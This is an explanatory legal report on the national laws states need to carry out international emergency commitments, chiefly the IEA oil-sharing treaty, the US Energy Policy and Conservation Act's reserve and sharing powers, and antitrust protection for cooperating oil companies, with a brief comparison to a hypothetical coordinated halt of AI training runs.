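# Domestic Legal Authority to Carry Out International Emergency Commitments

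## What a government needs at home before it can keep an emergency promise abroad

Domestic legal authority is the power that a country's own law gives its officials over the people, companies and property inside it. Governments that promise each other help in an emergency need this authority because someone else usually has to carry out the promise, such as an oil company shipping crude or a laboratory reporting cases. Since the 1970s, many states have passed laws giving themselves this power for oil shortages and disease outbreaks. A national law that gives officials the power to do what a treaty requires is called implementing legislation. It is also a standby law if the legislature passes it before any emergency and its powers take effect only when a stated condition arises.

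### An international duty and a domestic power

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a refinery owner in Texas or Rotterdam is not a party to it. An official who orders that owner to hand over a cargo therefore needs a rule of national law that permits the order and lets a court punish refusal. Without such a rule, the company can lawfully refuse, leaving the state in breach of its obligations to its treaty partners.

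Countries differ in how far a treaty can supply that rule by itself. Britain is a dualist state, one that treats international and domestic law as separate systems. Ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without a grant from Parliament. But "a treaty is not part of English law" until legislation incorporates it, as Lord Oliver wrote in the Tin Council case, quoted by the London barristers' chambers The 36 Group (2023). The UK Supreme Court relied on the same principle in *Miller*, the 2017 case about leaving the European Union. *Brexit, Miller, and the Regulation of Treaty Withdrawal* quotes the court as saying that ministers cannot use the prerogative to change statute or common law unless an act of Parliament allows it. New Zealand shares this tradition, and its *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* gives powers to the Governor-General in Council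 and the energy minister expressly so that the country can carry out the oil treaty described below.

The Netherlands is a monist state, where treaties can take effect directly. Under Articles 93 and 94 of its constitution, provisions of treaties and of decisions by international institutions that can bind everyone "by virtue of their contents" do so once the government publishes them, and they take precedence over conflicting Dutch statutes (NUS Centre for International Law, *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice*, 2012).

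Even under this rule, a treaty needs implementing legislation if its contents are too general for a court to apply directly. The oil treaty requires each country to "take the necessary measures" so that oil can be shared. A court cannot work out from this which company owes how many barrels to whom, or what the penalty is. So the Dutch parliament, too, passed a statute, the *Wet uitvoering Internationaal Energieprogramma* (Staatsblad, 1979), more than four years after the treaty was signed. For emergency agreements, the difference between monist and dualist states is therefore smaller than the textbooks suggest.

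### Treaties and executive agreements in the United States

American law mixes the two approaches. The Constitution calls treaties the supreme law of the land, yet courts apply only some of their provisions directly. A self-executing provision has the force of a federal statute from the moment the treaty takes effect. A non-self-executing provision binds the United States under international law, but courts will not enforce it until Congress legislates, and existing law applies in the meantime. If Congress never acts, the country may be in default. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress, writes that lower courts have treated provisions that require spending, and probably those that create crimes or raise taxes, as non-self-executing whatever their wording, because the Constitution reserves those matters to Congress. Emergency agreements soon meet this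 limit, since stockpiles cost money and orders need penalties to enforce them.

A US president cannot turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law alone; Congress must pass a statute. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican on death row in Texas. In a case that Mexico brought, the International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must reconsider convictions like his because the authorities had not respected the prisoners' right to consular help. In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. The justices accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally and called the President's reasons for seeking compliance "plainly compelling", but they held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum displaced Texas law.

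The Court used a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Under it, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when Congress opposes it. A standby law puts the president in the strongest of those positions before the emergency begins.

Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of American international commitments are executive agreements, which bind the country internationally but do not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. Congress authorises some of them by ordinary legislation, as it did the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others rest on an earlier treaty. A sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rests on the president's own constitutional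 powers. Some scholars now argue for a further type, which a president could conclude without specific authorisation if existing law already let him carry it out and Congress had not objected. Critics say this breaches the separation of powers. Even under this broader view, the president must already have the domestic power to carry out the agreement, since signing it does not create that power except in a few fields, such as settling claims with foreign governments.

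### The oil treaty and the health regulations

Sixteen oil-consuming countries adopted the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* in November 1974, after the oil embargo of 1973–74. It created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and gave members four main duties. Under the 2018 text, each member must keep emergency reserves, originally equal to 60 days of net oil imports and later 90. It must also have a programme ready for cutting consumption ("demand restraint"), share oil with other members in a severe shortage, and supply information on the oil market and oil companies, which it has to obtain from the companies. A shortfall of 7 percent of recent consumption triggers the emergency duties. If the group as a whole has a shortfall of that size, every member cuts consumption by 7 percent; if the shortfall reaches 12 percent, the cut rises to 10 percent. If a single country has the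 shortfall, it absorbs the first 7 percent and the others make up the rest.

Under the sharing rule, if members that together normally burn 100 units of oil a day have a supply of only 90, each cuts consumption by 7 percent. This lowers the total to 93, and the remaining gap of 3 comes out of reserves in proportion to each country's reserve commitment. A country that normally burns 20 units and has a quarter of the group's commitment may consume 18.6. Of that, 0.75 should come from its reserves, so its "supply right" is 17.85. If its own production and net imports total 16, the others owe it 1.85. If they total 19, it owes the others 1.15, and in most member countries that oil belongs to private companies.

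The process starts when the IEA's secretariat formally finds that the shortfall has happened or is likely. A management committee then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which all members sit, has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to stop or change the measures. If it does neither, members must carry them out within 15 days. Under the voting weights in the 2018 text, at least 22 of the 29 members had to vote to prevent activation when the shortage hit the whole group. Unless the Board sets another limit, the treaty allows about 23 days at most from finding to action, which is very little time to draft and pass a statute. Article 66 therefore requires every member to take any legislative measures needed to carry out the treaty and the Board's decisions.

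The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the World Health Organization's binding rules on disease emergencies. Member states adopted the present version in 2005, and it came into force in 2007. The regulations bind every member that does not opt out within a set period, so a country can acquire the duties without a vote in its parliament. The Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern and then issues non-binding recommendations. National law applies the binding duties, chiefly to detect and report outbreaks, to laboratories, airports and travellers.

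### How the United States joined the oil treaty

The United States signed the IEP Agreement on November 18, 1974, and applied it provisionally as an executive agreement. Under Article 68, signatories had to apply the treaty only as far as their existing legislation allowed, so for the first year the United States was committed to roughly what its laws already permitted it to do.

Congress supplied the missing powers in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA), which became law on December 22, 1975. On January 9, 1976, the government gave notice that it consented to be bound by the treaty. Its stated reason, according to the US Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President to Respond to a Severe Energy Supply Interruption* (1982), was that it had complied with its constitutional procedures by obtaining the necessary legislation. The treaty's deadline for such notices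 was May 1, 1975, although the Governing Board could extend it. Passing the law first kept the United States from taking on obligations its officials had no power to carry out, but the process took nearly fourteen months, even though the embargo was recent.

The statute, EPCA, never fully matched the treaty, the IEP Agreement. EPCA provides that nothing in its international oil provisions counts as congressional approval of the treaty's terms, which makes the treaty hard to class as one that Congress authorised. It also defines the programme as the agreement signed in 1974, with allowance for new members and technical corrections, so powers under EPCA do not cover later substantive changes.

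National laws may take years to follow a change in an international regime. In December 1981 the Governing Board adopted a decision on "subcrisis" disruptions, those below the 7 percent trigger. It committed nobody to particular measures but left open the possibility that the Board would agree on some later. The US Department of Justice concluded that if the Board ever called for oil-sharing in such a case, the President would have no power under EPCA's sharing provisions to direct it. The Dutch act of 1979 had a similar limit until an amending statute, the *wijziging van de Wet Uitvoering Internationaal Energieprogramma* (Staatsblad, 1990), extended it to subcrisis decisions almost nine years after the Board had acted.

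### What a halt to AI training would ask

A coordinated halt would be a stop to specified AI training runs that several states order together under an agreement. A training run is the computation that produces a new model, and it often takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. To carry out a halt, a state would have to know which runs are under way and in whose data centres, order the developer or the data-centre operator to stop, check that the machines had stopped, and punish refusal, all before the run finished. No such agreement is in force, so the closest experience comes from the oil and health laws, which governments wrote to carry out standing international commitments and have since used, amended and in some cases let lapse. The comparison is imperfect because an oil release often means that a government sells barrels it already owns, while a halt would forbid private firms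 to continue lawful work, which is closer to quarantine.

### Six questions for an emergency law

Statutes of this kind read very differently, but asking the same six questions about each one shows what it can do. The answers are unusually clear for the Dutch act of 1979, as first passed.

1. Who decides? The Minister of Economic Affairs orders deliveries of oil. Rationing powers, borrowed from a law of 1939, need a royal decree.
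2. On what finding? The act requires no separate Dutch finding that an emergency exists. Activation of the treaty's emergency system opens the powers.
3. Over whom? Delivery orders go to producers and traders working in the Netherlands. The duty to supply information also covers importers, exporters, storage operators and pipeline owners.
4. With what compulsion? The minister can name the quantity, the recipient and the terms, or requisition the oil against compensation. Inspectors may enter any premises except homes, and disobeying an order is an economic offence. A company that shows it did everything reasonably possible counts as having complied.
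5. How soon? The minister sets the deadline in the order. A company can appeal, but a ruling in its favour takes effect only from the day the tribunal gives it. Parliament dropped that last rule in 1990.
6. Until when? The act has no expiry date, and delivery orders stay in force after the international emergency ends unless the minister decides otherwise.

American law differs from Dutch law most on the finding and the end date. According to the IEA's *United States' legislation on oil security*, the President must make his own finding that the treaty requires a rule directing companies to share oil, and must send both the rule and the finding to Congress. The rule can stay in effect for no more than twelve months after Congress receives it. Dutch law saves time in an emergency by not requiring a separate national finding. An IEA decision is therefore enough to make emergency powers over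 companies in the Netherlands available, though a Dutch minister still chooses whether to use them.

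## The US oil statute of 1975 and the President's power to release reserves

EPCA grants separate powers, each with its own conditions, so a president who may sell oil from the government's reserve can still lack the power to make a company send a cargo to an ally. The original act covered exports, production, consumption, emergency stocks and the sharing duties of the IEP Agreement, but Congress has since repealed large parts of it. In an emergency, the president now has mainly the power to sell or lend the government's own oil, plus a much narrower power to direct oil that companies own.

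The government stores its oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (SPR), a set of salt-dome caverns in Texas and Louisiana. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the 1975 text authorised a stock of up to 1 billion barrels, with at least 150 million in place within three years.

The most detailed official reading of the act is the Department of Justice's memorandum of November 15, 1982. Congress ordered it that August, in a law that also tightened some of EPCA's international provisions. Several of the powers the memorandum lists no longer exist, but the statutory sections on selling reserve oil and on sharing oil with allies still exist in recognisable form.

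### Selling oil after a presidential finding

Under section 161, the Secretary of Energy may hold an emergency sale only after the President has made a finding. In the ordinary case, the President must find that one of two things requires drawdown and sale: a "severe energy supply interruption", or the obligations of the United States under the "international energy program", which is EPCA's name for the IEP Agreement. A severe energy supply interruption, as the Department of Energy sets out in *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown*, is a national energy supply shortage which the President determines:

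1. is an emergency, or is likely to become one, and is significant in both scope and duration;
2. may cause major harm to national safety or the national economy; and
3. results, or is likely to result, from an interruption in imported supplies, an interruption in domestic supplies, or sabotage or an act of God.

In 1982 the list of causes did not include domestic supplies, so a breakdown in American production counted only if sabotage or an act of God caused it. The IEA's country page also lists "an act of terrorism", which the Energy Department's version leaves out. The difference matters little, since a bomb on a pipeline would normally count as sabotage.

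Most of the wording favours a president who wants to act. The shortage need only be likely and the harm only possible. EPCA does not quantify "significant" or "major", and its definition does not include the treaty's 7 percent threshold. The President also decides whether the definition is met, and the Justice Department expected courts to give "substantial deference" to presidential judgments of necessity under EPCA's sharing provisions. The word "national" is the most likely obstacle. A disruption that empties storage tanks in Japan does not meet the definition unless it also causes, or is likely to cause, a shortage in the United States.

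Congress wrote the act with physical shortages in mind. *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, a 2017 Congressional Research Service report, explains that Congress deliberately left prices out of the original test. Legislators could not settle on a price that should trigger a release, and they worried that a published threshold would change how traders behaved and how much oil was kept in stock by companies.

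Congress broadened the definition of a severe interruption in October 1992, after the Gulf War. Under the amended section 161, which appears in the current U.S. Code as *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* (2023), a severe interruption also exists if the President determines that there is an emergency with a significant reduction in supply, that the emergency has severely increased petroleum prices, and that the increase is likely to cause major harm to the national economy.

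This alternative price test does not use the word "national" for the loss of supply. A president could therefore argue that a loss of oil abroad is enough if it raises prices at home. That reading fits a world market in which American refiners pay more whenever oil runs short elsewhere. The price test is stricter than the ordinary definition in two other respects. Economic harm must be likely, rather than merely possible, and the price rise must result from a loss of supply, so a surge in demand that doubled the price of crude would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service presents these price conditions as the whole definition of a severe interruption, which makes the President's power look narrower than it is.

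A president who relies on treaty obligations does not need to find a shortage or price rise in the United States. But this basis applies only if the IEP Agreement requires the United States to release oil, which is hard to show below the 7 percent trigger.

Once the President has made either finding, EPCA sets no limit on how much oil the Secretary may sell or for how long, so the limits are physical. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service put the reserve's maximum release rate at 4.4 million barrels a day, which the reserve could sustain for 90 days before the flow declined. According to the IEA, oil should start moving within 13 days of the finding under the Energy Department's procedures.

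The Secretary must sell reserve oil to the highest qualified bidder at a public sale. Until November 2000, when Congress removed the power, the Secretary could issue a rule allocating the oil in set amounts at set prices. The winning bidders now decide where the oil goes, so an American contribution to a collective action goes to the market rather than to any particular ally. The President may let buyers refine or exchange reserve oil abroad, but only as part of an arrangement to deliver refined products to the United States.

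### The limited drawdown of 1990

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The spill interrupted shipments of Alaskan oil and caused local shortages and price rises, but it did not clearly amount to a severe national interruption. Congress responded in 1990 with section 161(h), which lets the President release less oil on a less demanding finding.

The President must find that a circumstance not covered by the main test is, or is likely to become, an energy supply shortage "of significant scope or duration". The main test requires both scope and duration. The President must also find that a release would help directly and significantly to prevent or reduce the shortage's effects. The provision's 1990 text covered only domestic shortages. Congress added international shortages in 1992, which made the provision relevant to IEA requests.

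The Secretary of Defense must then find that the release will not impair national security, a condition dating from 2000, and the Secretary of Energy must find that it will not impair the country's ability to meet its IEP obligations, a condition dating from 2018. The 2018 condition can stop the United States from using up, in a minor shortage, oil that it might owe its partners in a major one.

The present limits in the U.S. Code are:

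- no more than 30 million barrels for each shortage;
- no more than 60 days for each shortage;
- no drawdown if the reserve holds less than 252.4 million barrels, and none that would take it below that level.

Selling 30 million barrels over the full 60 days averages 500,000 barrels a day. The floor can sharply reduce the amount available for sale. With 300 million barrels in the caverns, the Secretary could sell the full 30 million, but with 260 million, the Secretary could sell only 7.6 million. The Secretary reports to Congress every month during the drawdown.

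Published accounts of the floor differ because Congress kept lowering it. The floor was 500 million barrels until 2016, when Congress cut it to 450 million. Two laws in early 2018 lowered it to 350 million and then 340 million, and a 2021 law set the present figure. During part of this period, Congress also ordered sales of reserve oil to reduce the budget deficit. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 report still gives 500 million, while the IEA's country page gives 340 million. The IEA also gives 340 million as the most the Secretary may sell in one shortage, but the cap is 30 million.

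The Secretary has two smaller powers that need no presidential finding. The Secretary may sell or exchange up to 5 million barrels to test the reserve's procedures, normally after giving Congress 14 days' notice. If the Secretary finds that a severe interruption may be imminent, the Secretary may also stop filling the reserve and sell oil that the government has bought but not yet pumped into the caverns.

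### Lending oil without a presidential finding

An exchange is a loan of reserve oil that the borrower later returns with extra barrels. Its legal basis is section 160 of EPCA, codified as 42 U.S.C. 6240, which deals with acquiring oil. Under the current codified text, the Secretary "may acquire, place in storage, transport, or exchange" petroleum products. The section does not require a severe interruption, a treaty obligation or a decision by the President. When acquiring oil, the Secretary must pursue certain aims as far as practicable, including low cost, less national vulnerability to interruptions and little disturbance to the market.

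*Acquiring petroleum products by exchange*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the detailed procedure. A company that needs oil in an emergency writes to the Energy Department describing the event, its effect on the company and the company's failure to find another supply. It also states the quantity and quality of oil it wants and how long it expects the emergency to last. The department checks these points and decides "in its sole discretion" whether to approve the request. If it approves, the two sides negotiate a contract under which the company returns the original quantity plus a premium and covers the department's costs.

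The department can also start the process itself by inviting companies to bid for a stated quantity. The regulations do not require anyone to show an emergency for this. When choosing among bids, the department considers energy security and the types of crude and storage space it has available.

The premium the department can demand, in extra barrels, depends largely on oil prices. When oil for immediate delivery costs much more than oil for delivery months later, a borrower can sell the borrowed crude now and buy the replacement for less, so it will accept a higher premium. The policy research group Employ America puts the premium at 3 to 8 percent for an exchange in November 2021 and 18 to 22 percent for one in March 2026. At 20 percent, a company that borrows 1 million barrels owes 1.2 million. The reserve grows without a new appropriation from Congress, whereas after a sale the government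 has to pay for replacement oil. However, some companies may not want to owe crude, and with fewer bidders, less oil could reach the market or it could arrive later.

Large exchanges face a plausible legal objection. Section 154, in the U.S. Code's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, authorises "drawdown and distribution" only under section 161, and a loan takes oil out of the caverns just as a sale does. Section 161 lets the Secretary exchange reserve oil as a test, but only up to 5 million barrels. That cap would seem unnecessary if section 160 already allowed exchanges of any size.

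The opposing argument is that Congress also included the word "exchange" in section 160, without a cap, and that an exchange is a way of acquiring oil because the reserve holds more once the borrower has repaid. This is easy to accept when a refinery borrows a cargo after a storm, as in the emergency loan announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Authorizes Strategic Petroleum Reserve Exchange to Address Supply Disruptions* (2026). It is harder to accept when the government lends as much oil as in a major international release, as with the 172 million barrels in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Initiates Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange* (2026). The larger the loan and the later the repayment, the more an exchange resembles the kind of release for which Congress required a presidential finding.

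### Ordering companies to send oil abroad

Section 251 affects property the government does not own, unlike the sale or loan of government oil. It lets the President make a rule requiring companies that produce, transport, refine, distribute or store petroleum to take the steps needed for the United States to meet its sharing obligations under the IEP Agreement.

The power extends beyond American territory. Under the U.S. Code, the rule can cover any petroleum that a company under US jurisdiction owns or controls, including oil on its way to another country. For example, a president could redirect an American company's cargo sailing from Nigeria to Brazil. The rule can set both the quantities and the prices.

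Before the rule can take effect, the IEA must have activated oil-sharing through the treaty's procedure. The President must determine that the treaty requires sharing, which begins an "international energy supply emergency". The President then sends Congress the rule, the finding that it is needed, and a statement of when and how it will operate. Congress does not have to vote. The rule's twelve-month limit runs from the day Congress receives it, so a president who sends it early and waits loses part of that time.

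An amendment in August 1982 added two of these conditions. Some officials and lawyers had argued that the IEA's Governing Board could order sharing in a shortfall of less than 7 percent and that EPCA would then apply. Senator James McClure, who proposed the amendment, told the Senate that the powers should cover only disruptions "involving at least a 7-percent shortfall". The Justice Department treated his statement as settling the matter.

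Section 251 is also the only law that federal officials may use to make companies allocate oil to other countries to carry out the IEP Agreement. A president who cannot meet its conditions therefore cannot use a general emergency statute instead.

Compulsory sharing can be unfair to domestic companies. The President might, for example, order one refiner to give up a fifth of its crude to Italy while its competitors lose nothing. The Justice Department thought section 251 could support a limited "fair sharing" programme, in which competitors make up part of the refiner's loss, because companies might not cooperate with the IEA if doing so put them at a disadvantage. It doubted that the section could support general nationwide price and allocation controls, which would go well beyond what the treaty obligation required.

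Oil-sharing also depends on information about who holds oil and where. Section 254 lets the Secretary of State pass company data to the IEA. The government must first combine the figures, as far as feasible, so that nobody can identify the company behind them. During an international energy supply emergency, it may send data about oil-sharing without combining it. The President may withhold information if sending it would harm competition, break antitrust law or conflict with national security. Section 252 protects companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate with the IEA.

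### Restricting consumption

EPCA originally met the treaty's demand-restraint duty with "energy conservation contingency plans", which could impose reasonable restrictions on public or private energy use. The President had to prepare each plan in advance and send it to Congress with an account of its likely effects on jobs, prices, industry and the regions. Both houses had to approve it, a procedure the Justice Department considered unconstitutional. The President could then put the plan into effect only after finding that a severe interruption or the country's IEP obligations required it.

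Congress barred even approved plans from rationing fuel, imposing taxes, tariffs or user fees, or regulating petroleum prices. The plans could only restrict particular uses of energy. EPCA dealt with rationing separately, and the authority for it expired in September 1981.

Congress repealed the conservation-plan provisions in November 2000, so a president can no longer use EPCA to close petrol stations across the country on Sundays, for example. According to the IEA, EPCA now provides no national demand-restraint measures, although states can issue orders under their own laws. This does not automatically put the United States in breach of the treaty, which lets a country use reserves above its required minimum instead of cutting consumption. The Justice Department also thought a government could rely on higher prices to reduce demand.

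### Presidential discretion and the treaty of 1974

The Justice Department stressed that these powers are discretionary. EPCA permits a president to use the reserve when the treaty calls for it, but does not require it. Maintaining stocks is also discretionary. In 1982 the Energy Department told the government's lawyers that private companies held enough oil to meet the US reserve commitment, and no statute required the President to use any particular reserve for that purpose. A president could therefore comply with EPCA and still leave the United States in breach of the IEP Agreement.

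Congress withheld approval of the treaty's terms in section 255, but the section still lets officials use EPCA's standby powers to carry out IEP obligations. EPCA covers only the agreement as signed in 1974, and this limit has more practical effect. If members amended the treaty to lower the sharing threshold from 7 percent to 5 and the United States accepted the change, it could owe oil to its partners under international law, but section 251 would not let the President order companies to supply it. The President also could not cite the amended duty as an "obligation" when selling from the reserve. The sale would require a severe interruption or the conditions for a limited drawdown, and compulsory sharing would require a new statute.

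### A 5 percent shortfall

A hypothetical case illustrates the conditions that current law places on the President. Suppose IEA members normally consume 40 million barrels a day and a war cuts their supply by 2 million, or 5 percent. The Governing Board asks members to release stocks. The IEA says a country's share of a release generally follows its share of members' consumption. In this example, the US share is 45 percent, or 900,000 barrels a day.

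| Power | Position at 5 percent |
|---|---|
| Sale without a volume limit, section 161(d) | Open if the President finds a severe energy supply interruption |
| Limited drawdown, section 161(h) | Open if the President and both secretaries make their findings and stocks exceed the floor |
| Exchange, section 160 | Open without a presidential finding |
| Compulsory sharing by companies, section 251 | Shut, because the IEA has not activated sharing |
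| National limits on consumption under EPCA | Shut, because Congress repealed the power |

The President's safest course for a large sale is to find that a severe supply interruption exists. If American imports have fallen enough to threaten a shortage, the ordinary definition applies. If the main effect is a jump in prices, the 1992 test may apply instead. The IEA's request is useful evidence of a serious disruption, but the President must still make the finding under US law.

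If the evidence does not support that finding, a limited drawdown of up to 30 million barrels may still be possible. At 900,000 barrels a day, that would last only 33 days, and a full 60-day response would take 54 million barrels. An exchange could supply the other 24 million if enough companies were willing to borrow oil.

Treaty obligations are a weaker basis for a sale. A request that members may refuse does not oblige the United States to release oil. Article 22 of the IEP Agreement, however, lets the Governing Board activate emergency measures "not provided for" in the treaty by unanimous vote, and Article 66 requires members to carry out the Board's decisions. The Justice Department thought such a binding decision could arguably create an obligation within the meaning of section 161, though it acknowledged room for debate. Because the vote must be unanimous, the United States could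 not acquire the obligation without its own consent.

Past practice also favours the severe-interruption finding. In *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2020), the Congressional Research Service counts three presidential releases through 2019 that the United States coordinated with other IEA members in response to severe interruptions. Its 2017 report describes the same sales, in 1991, 2005 and 2011, as meeting IEA obligations, which is a separate legal ground for a release. The 2011 sale came to 30.64 million barrels, just over the cap on a limited drawdown.

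The President cannot use section 251 even if the Governing Board votes unanimously for compulsory sharing, because EPCA requires activation under the treaty's 7 percent procedure. The Justice Department also questioned whether the Board could order sharing below that level. Article 22 covers measures the treaty does not provide for, but the treaty already provides for sharing and sets a threshold for it.

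The President might still turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a general statute for controlling foreign-owned property and transactions in a declared emergency. The Justice Department concluded that the legality of an order under that act would depend on why the President issued it. The President could not use the act solely to carry out the Board's sharing decision, because section 251 is exclusive. But if the shortage threatened American security, foreign policy or the economy, and the act's own conditions were met, the President could independently decide to direct oil supplies and could consider the same facts that had led to the Board's decision.

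One country in the example may also have a larger shortage than the group average. If Italy had lost 12 percent of its normal supply while other members lost less, the IEA could activate the treaty's sharing system for Italy alone. Italy would absorb the first 7 percent, and the other members would share responsibility for the remaining 5 percent. The President could then use section 251, even though the group's total shortfall was still 5 percent.

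## Antitrust protection for oil companies that help the International Energy Agency, 1975 to 1998

Compulsory orders under section 251 are a last resort. The IEA's oil-sharing system relies first on companies that volunteer to redirect their own cargoes, and on company data showing where those cargoes are. When the IEA was designing the system in 1975, some 30 companies handled an estimated 80 to 90 percent of international trade in non-communist oil, according to *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program* (1977), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Governments were therefore asking most of an industry to plan together, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Congress's compromise, section 252 of EPCA, lets companies cooperate under federal supervision and gives them a defense if someone sues them for it.

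### Why helping could land a company in court

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide markets or otherwise agree to restrain trade. An oil-sharing exercise closely resembles dividing markets, because supply managers from rival companies meet in Paris, compare how much crude each has, and work out which countries their tankers will serve. Even if nobody mentions prices, a manager who learns that a competitor's refinery will run short next month knows where to charge more. The Justice Department can prosecute, and customers or competitors can sue for three times their losses. A company cannot safely assume that a court will excuse its participation because governments asked for the meeting.

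A company that diverts oil voluntarily also risks being sued for breach of contract. If it owes 500,000 barrels to a refinery in New Jersey and sends them to Italy at the IEA's request, the refinery has to buy replacement oil in a rising market and can sue for the difference. Had the President ordered the diversion under section 251, the company could cite that order in its defense, but a company that acts voluntarily cannot.

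In 1985, oil companies said they would not join in oil-sharing voluntarily without protection against both kinds of suit, according to GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*.

### A defense in place of an exemption

The government's first agreement with the companies, approved in April 1975, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the President grant limited exemptions from antitrust law for national security purposes. Congress wanted closer oversight of the IEA's work, so in section 252 it created new procedures, made them the only way to get antitrust protection, and replaced the companies' immunity with a defense. A new Voluntary Agreement took effect on March 21, 1976.

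Although Section 252 still uses the word "immunity" in places, it provides a defense to antitrust suits rather than an exemption from antitrust law. A plaintiff can sue, and the company must then satisfy the court that it met the conditions for protection.

### How section 252 works

The Voluntary Agreement is a standing framework that sets out which companies take part, what they may discuss and what records they keep. A plan of action describes what they may do with oil in an emergency. The current text of section 252 (*International voluntary agreements* in the U.S. Code) requires a plan to list the types of action it covers and to be as specific as circumstances reasonably allow.

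A company joins the voluntary agreement after the Secretary of Energy proposes it, the Attorney General approves, and the company accepts the invitation in writing. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) lists eleven participants, among them Exxon, Mobil, Chevron and Texaco. A participant can leave on 30 days' notice, but in an emergency the Secretary can postpone its departure by up to 60 days.

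No agreement or plan can operate until the Attorney General has consulted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, and approved it. Both take part in the drafting from the beginning and can propose alternatives that would harm competition less. They must receive the text 20 days before it takes effect, but the Secretary can shorten that period with the Attorney General's consent during an international energy supply emergency. Such an emergency begins when the President determines that the treaty requires oil-sharing. Each determination lasts at most 90 days, though the President can renew it. Under the Voluntary Agreement, a plan counts as approved during an emergency if neither official objects within the notice period.

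A full-time federal employee must be present whenever companies meet to develop or carry out an agreement or plan. Ordinarily, a federal employee must also call and chair the meeting, and the public may attend. Congress relaxed the rules on calling, chairing and public attendance for bodies that the IEA creates, because American officials could not reasonably insist on chairing them.

**Records.** A full record must be kept of every meeting, with a verbatim transcript where practicable, and of every relevant conversation outside it. A company that fails to keep its records can lose its antitrust defense. The public can inspect the records, except for material such as trade secrets and classified information. GAO (1993) reported that, in practice, officials had classified large parts of the transcripts regardless of their content.

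The IEA's first full test of oil-sharing, in October and November 1976, shows how this monitoring worked. Seven supply experts at a time, from four American and three foreign companies, coordinated 31 companies' response to a simulated shortage. Federal employees recorded 236 formal meetings, some as short as a minute. If the experts called an unplanned meeting and no federal monitor was free, they waited for one. The experts also filled in 338 daily forms covering 1,191 unmonitored conversations, and marked about 14 percent of those as possibly touching on confidential data.

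For the test, officials let the experts exchange modified 1975 supply figures along with information on the capacity of refineries, ports and pipelines. They barred the exchange of prices, long-term investment plans and most data on costs and market shares. When the experts asked for the real 1975 figures to check the modified ones, the monitors refused because they thought the risk to competition outweighed the need.

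To use the antitrust defense, a company that is sued must prove that it was developing an agreement or plan, or carrying out an approved one, and that it followed section 252 and the rules made under it. If it relies on an approved document, it must also prove that the document specified its conduct or that the conduct was "within the reasonable contemplation" of the document. The defense fails if the plaintiff proves that the company acted for the purpose of injuring competition, which is the only part of the defense on which the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

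Vague plans are risky for companies. Suppose a plan permits "rescheduling of tankers" and two companies also agree to share a storage terminal. A court would have to decide, possibly years after the emergency, whether the plan reasonably contemplated the terminal deal. Under the Voluntary Agreement, however, companies do not lose their defense because an official failed to take a required step.

A company sued for breach of contract can argue in its defense that the breach resulted "predominantly" from carrying out an approved agreement or plan. This defense covers only actions taken during an international energy supply emergency, so it does not protect a company that breaks a contract while helping with a smaller disruption.

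The Attorney General can amend or revoke an agreement or plan at any time, but revocation removes antitrust protection only for later actions. If companies divert a tanker on Monday under a valid plan and the Attorney General revokes the plan on Tuesday, they are still protected for Monday's diversion. Without that rule, companies could not rely on an approval, because a later revocation could expose them to antitrust claims for what they had already done.

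In 1981 there was still no detailed plan for what companies could do in an emergency. The Attorney General added a Second Plan of Action in 1988, and GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988) explains that it protects only transactions in which companies deal with the IEA, not changes they choose to make to their own schedules. An earlier draft had covered some of those changes, but the drafters had trouble ensuring that companies would report enough for the antitrust agencies to monitor them. Even the narrower plan is not used until the President finds that an emergency exists.

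### The 1984 decision on stocks

Congress based section 252 on the emergency system in the 1974 treaty. Until 1998, its antitrust protection covered the treaty's "allocation and information provisions", meaning the oil-sharing system and the collection of data on the oil market. Companies could use this protection when they planned or tested oil-sharing, as well as during a real emergency.

During the Iranian crisis of 1979, world oil prices rose by 160 percent even though the shortage did not reach 7 percent, the treaty's threshold for oil-sharing, according to GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981). On July 11, 1984, largely at American urging, the IEA's Governing Board adopted a decision called "Stocks and Supply Disruptions". Members would coordinate releases from government-owned and government-controlled stocks in any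 disruption likely to cause severe economic harm, whether or not it was big enough to activate oil-sharing.

Section 252 did not cover that work. Congress amended the section in July 1985, a year after the decision. Under the amendment, a new plan had to go to Congress, normally for 90 days of continuous session, before companies could claim protection for rescheduling their own supplies under it. The amendment did not extend the defense to stock releases.

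The limits of section 252 first mattered after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The IEA prepared a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available to the market, 2 million of them from stocks and the rest through lower consumption and fuel switching. Members activated it on January 11, 1991. The Department of Energy later acknowledged that, because of section 252's limits, the IEA could not ask American companies for their views while preparing the plan.

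It is hard to say how much damage this did. The plan went ahead, and GAO noted that members regarded it as a success. Governments could release their own stocks without advice from companies such as Exxon. But companies know which refineries can process which crude and where tankers are free, and a government that releases the wrong grade in the wrong port may add little to usable supply. The IEA managed without that advice once, but this is weak evidence that it could do so in a larger or longer disruption.

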